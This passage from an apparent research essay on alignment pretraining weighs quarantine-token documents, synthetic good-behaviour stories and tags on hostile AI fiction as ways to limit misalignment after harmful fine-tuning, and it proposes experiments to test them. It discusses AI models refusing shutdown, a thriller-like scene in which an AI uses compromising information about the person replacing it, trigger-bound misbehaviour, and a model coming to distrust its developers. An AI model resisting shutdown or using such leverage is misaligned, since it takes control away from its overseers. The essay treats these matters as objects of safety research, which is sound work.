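| No quarantine documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |

With an ordinary prompt, the documents more than halved both kinds of misalignment. But most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt contained the English word "quarantine", even without the special token. Before the harmful fine-tuning, prompts with that word had almost no effect. A developer can stop users from entering a special token, but can't ban every word related to its meaning.

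The meaning of the quarantine documents explains only part of the effect. Misalignment also fell, by an average of 9 points on risky advice and 13 points elsewhere, when the documents instead described an AI that talks constantly about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge in this mode, or one that behaves equally well everywhere. More data didn't reliably help. With 1.8 billion tokens of quarantine documents, the misalignment rates were 38% and 26%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with so many examples, the bad behaviour may become more prominent than the statement that it belongs only to one mode. The method was ineffective at 30 billion parameters and had mixed results at 550 billion, though they had tuned it only for the 120-billion model.

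Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the new token on risky advice and about as well on other misalignment, so there is little reason yet to prefer the token. But the experiment shows that documents seen before post-training can limit the effects of harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues' good examples did not do this, although the two studies used very different models.

### Whether synthetic documents could backfire

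Adding good examples usually means adding machine-written documents, and some people worry that this could backfire. A capable model might recognise the documents as fabricated, because they read like machine-written text and nothing else in the corpus refers to them. If it later learned that its developers had inserted them to influence its character, it might settle on a persona that distrusts those developers. Fiction contains many characters who rebel after discovering that someone has built a false world around them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can learn less from unreliable sources, which makes it a little more plausible that a model would treat fabricated documents differently.

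Defenders of the method reply that nobody has shown this happening. Most base models probably don't know during pretraining that they are in training, so a model would have to remember the documents later and distinguish them from all the other synthetic text it had seen. Developers could also label the documents as synthetic stories written to give the model a good starting point, so there would be no deception to discover. Upsampling real documents about cooperation would avoid the problem too, but there may not be enough of them.

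Slocum and colleagues found that credible sources and warnings had little effect on belief in plausible claims, which suggests that an honest label would not make the stories less effective. Sceptics answer that those experiments used roughly 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion, and that belief in false claims contradicting basic knowledge remained fragile. In a larger model with a more coherent picture of the world, belief in many more synthetic claims might be fragile.

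The same evidence counts against using tags to contain hostile stories about AI. If labelling a story about a good AI as fiction doesn't weaken its effect on the model, labelling a story about a bad AI as fiction probably won't either. Anyone who expects labels to weaken only the hostile stories needs a reason why the two cases differ.

Developers may be able to supply such a reason, because they choose what the rest of the corpus contains. Untagged text could confirm the good behaviour and contradict the bad behaviour. If labels matter only when they predict something about other training data, as the fine-tuning studies suggest, the model could learn to show the good behaviour even without its label, but the bad behaviour only when its label is present. The labels would still have to be accurate. If developers put a real newspaper's URL on a fabricated article, they would teach the model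 that its tags are unreliable, which Hubinger and colleagues warned against.

### Keeping knowledge without the behaviour

Tags need to work in opposite ways to save training data and to contain bad behaviour. MeCo saves data only if the model can use what it learned from tagged documents when no tag is present. Containment requires that dispositions learned from tagged documents stay out of untagged use. For example, a model that learns from tagged stories how a hostile AI behaves shouldn't behave that way without the tag.

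In principle the two can be compatible, because questions about hostile AI usually differ from situations in which the model has to act. A question about the plot of a story shows that it concerns a story, while a request to shut down doesn't. Suppose AIs refuse to shut down 80% of the time in hostile-AI fiction and 5% of the time in all other text about AI. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an ideal predictor continues an untagged prompt with a refusal, depending on how much of the untagged text about AI is hostile fiction:

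| Prompt | 30% hostile fiction | 3% hostile fiction | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shutdown request, fits both kinds of text equally | 28% | 7% | 5% |
| Dramatic scene, 20 times as likely in hostile fiction | 72% | 34% | 5% |
| Question about a plot, 1,000 times as likely in hostile fiction | 80% | 78% | 5% |

Cutting the share of hostile fiction in the cooldown from 30% to 3% removes most of the refusals on a plain request and barely changes the predictor's answers about the plot. Cutting it to zero also removes the refusals, but the predictor then gets the plot wrong. A real network wouldn't forget so completely, but this is some evidence for keeping a small amount of hostile fiction in the cooldown.

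Dramatic scenes are harder to deal with. When an AI discovers a plan to replace it, along with compromising information about the person responsible, the situation resembles a thriller, so the prompt itself works as a tag. Refusals in such scenes remain at 34% with the small share of fiction, so containment would be weakest in high-stakes situations, where it matters most.

Changing the mix of late training data would also shift a standard model, but tags might make the change more effective. A standard model has learned how common hostile fiction is from hundreds of billions of untagged tokens, and a short final phase has to overcome that. A tagged model has seen the fiction only in tagged documents, so the final phase could determine, almost from scratch, how often the model produces it when no tag is present. Nobody has tested this hypothesis.

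The fine-tuning studies suggest that contrasting examples may help separate knowledge from disposition. Labelled false claims mostly spread to contexts without the label, whereas bad behaviour often stayed largely within its training context. But the experiments on behaviour often included normal answers in other contexts, while those on false claims had no comparable examples. This difference in training data may matter more than whether the model is learning a fact or a behaviour.

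O'Brien and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging because it tested both in the same model. In some runs, the harmful advice was also in German, in capital letters or in the style of Shakespeare. The writing style carried over to ordinary use to varying degrees, but much of the harmful behaviour did not. The quarantine documents had described unsafe conduct as belonging to the special mode but hadn't mentioned style. So a model can learn two things under one label and generalise them differently. However, writing style is different from knowledge, and nobody has run the same comparison with facts from tagged documents.

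If contrast is what matters, the best cooldown would contain untagged examples of AI systems behaving well, along with ordinary factual text about AI and its risks. The examples would contradict the hostile stories' portrayal of how an AI assistant acts, but not the stories' other content. The cooldown needn't be long, since half a billion tokens of good examples near the end of training greatly changed behaviour in Tice and colleagues' tests, although those models were trained without tags. Tagging is worth the extra work only if it adds something that good examples don't provide, such as protection in dramatic situations or after harmful fine-tuning.

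Contrast could also do harm by tying the bad behaviour more strongly to the tag, as in the experiment with the name Michael. Conditional misbehaviour can still be an improvement, since Dubiński and colleagues note that common interventions often make misbehaviour rarer even when the trigger is present.

### How to test the proposal

Tice and colleagues released their models and synthetic documents, so a small test of containment would need fairly few resources. Adding bad examples in a final billion tokens raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 74%. Researchers could repeat this stage with a tag in front of every bad example, then ask the same questions without the tag. If the rate stayed near 74%, the tag would have failed to contain the examples' effect. If it fell towards 45%, they would need to check that the model had still learned what the documents said, for example by asking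 about invented details in them.

Further runs could add untagged good examples, with and without tags on the bad ones, to show whether tags have any effect beyond that of the good examples. Another run should give the same tag to a random half of the documents, because O'Brien and colleagues found that even quarantine documents about baking had some effect. The researchers should then repeat the tests after fine-tuning on risky advice, and include long agentic tasks if the model can do them. A full training run took about 20,000 GPU hours for 550 billion tokens, so a stage of 1 billion tokens should take roughly 40 GPU hours.

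This would test tags on synthetic documents late in training, after the model has read a great deal of untagged text about AI. The proposal is to tag real stories and articles from the start of training. Testing that would require pretraining at least two models from scratch, one with tags and one without, and giving both the same late training data. At the scale of Tice and colleagues' models, this would take about 40,000 GPU hours.
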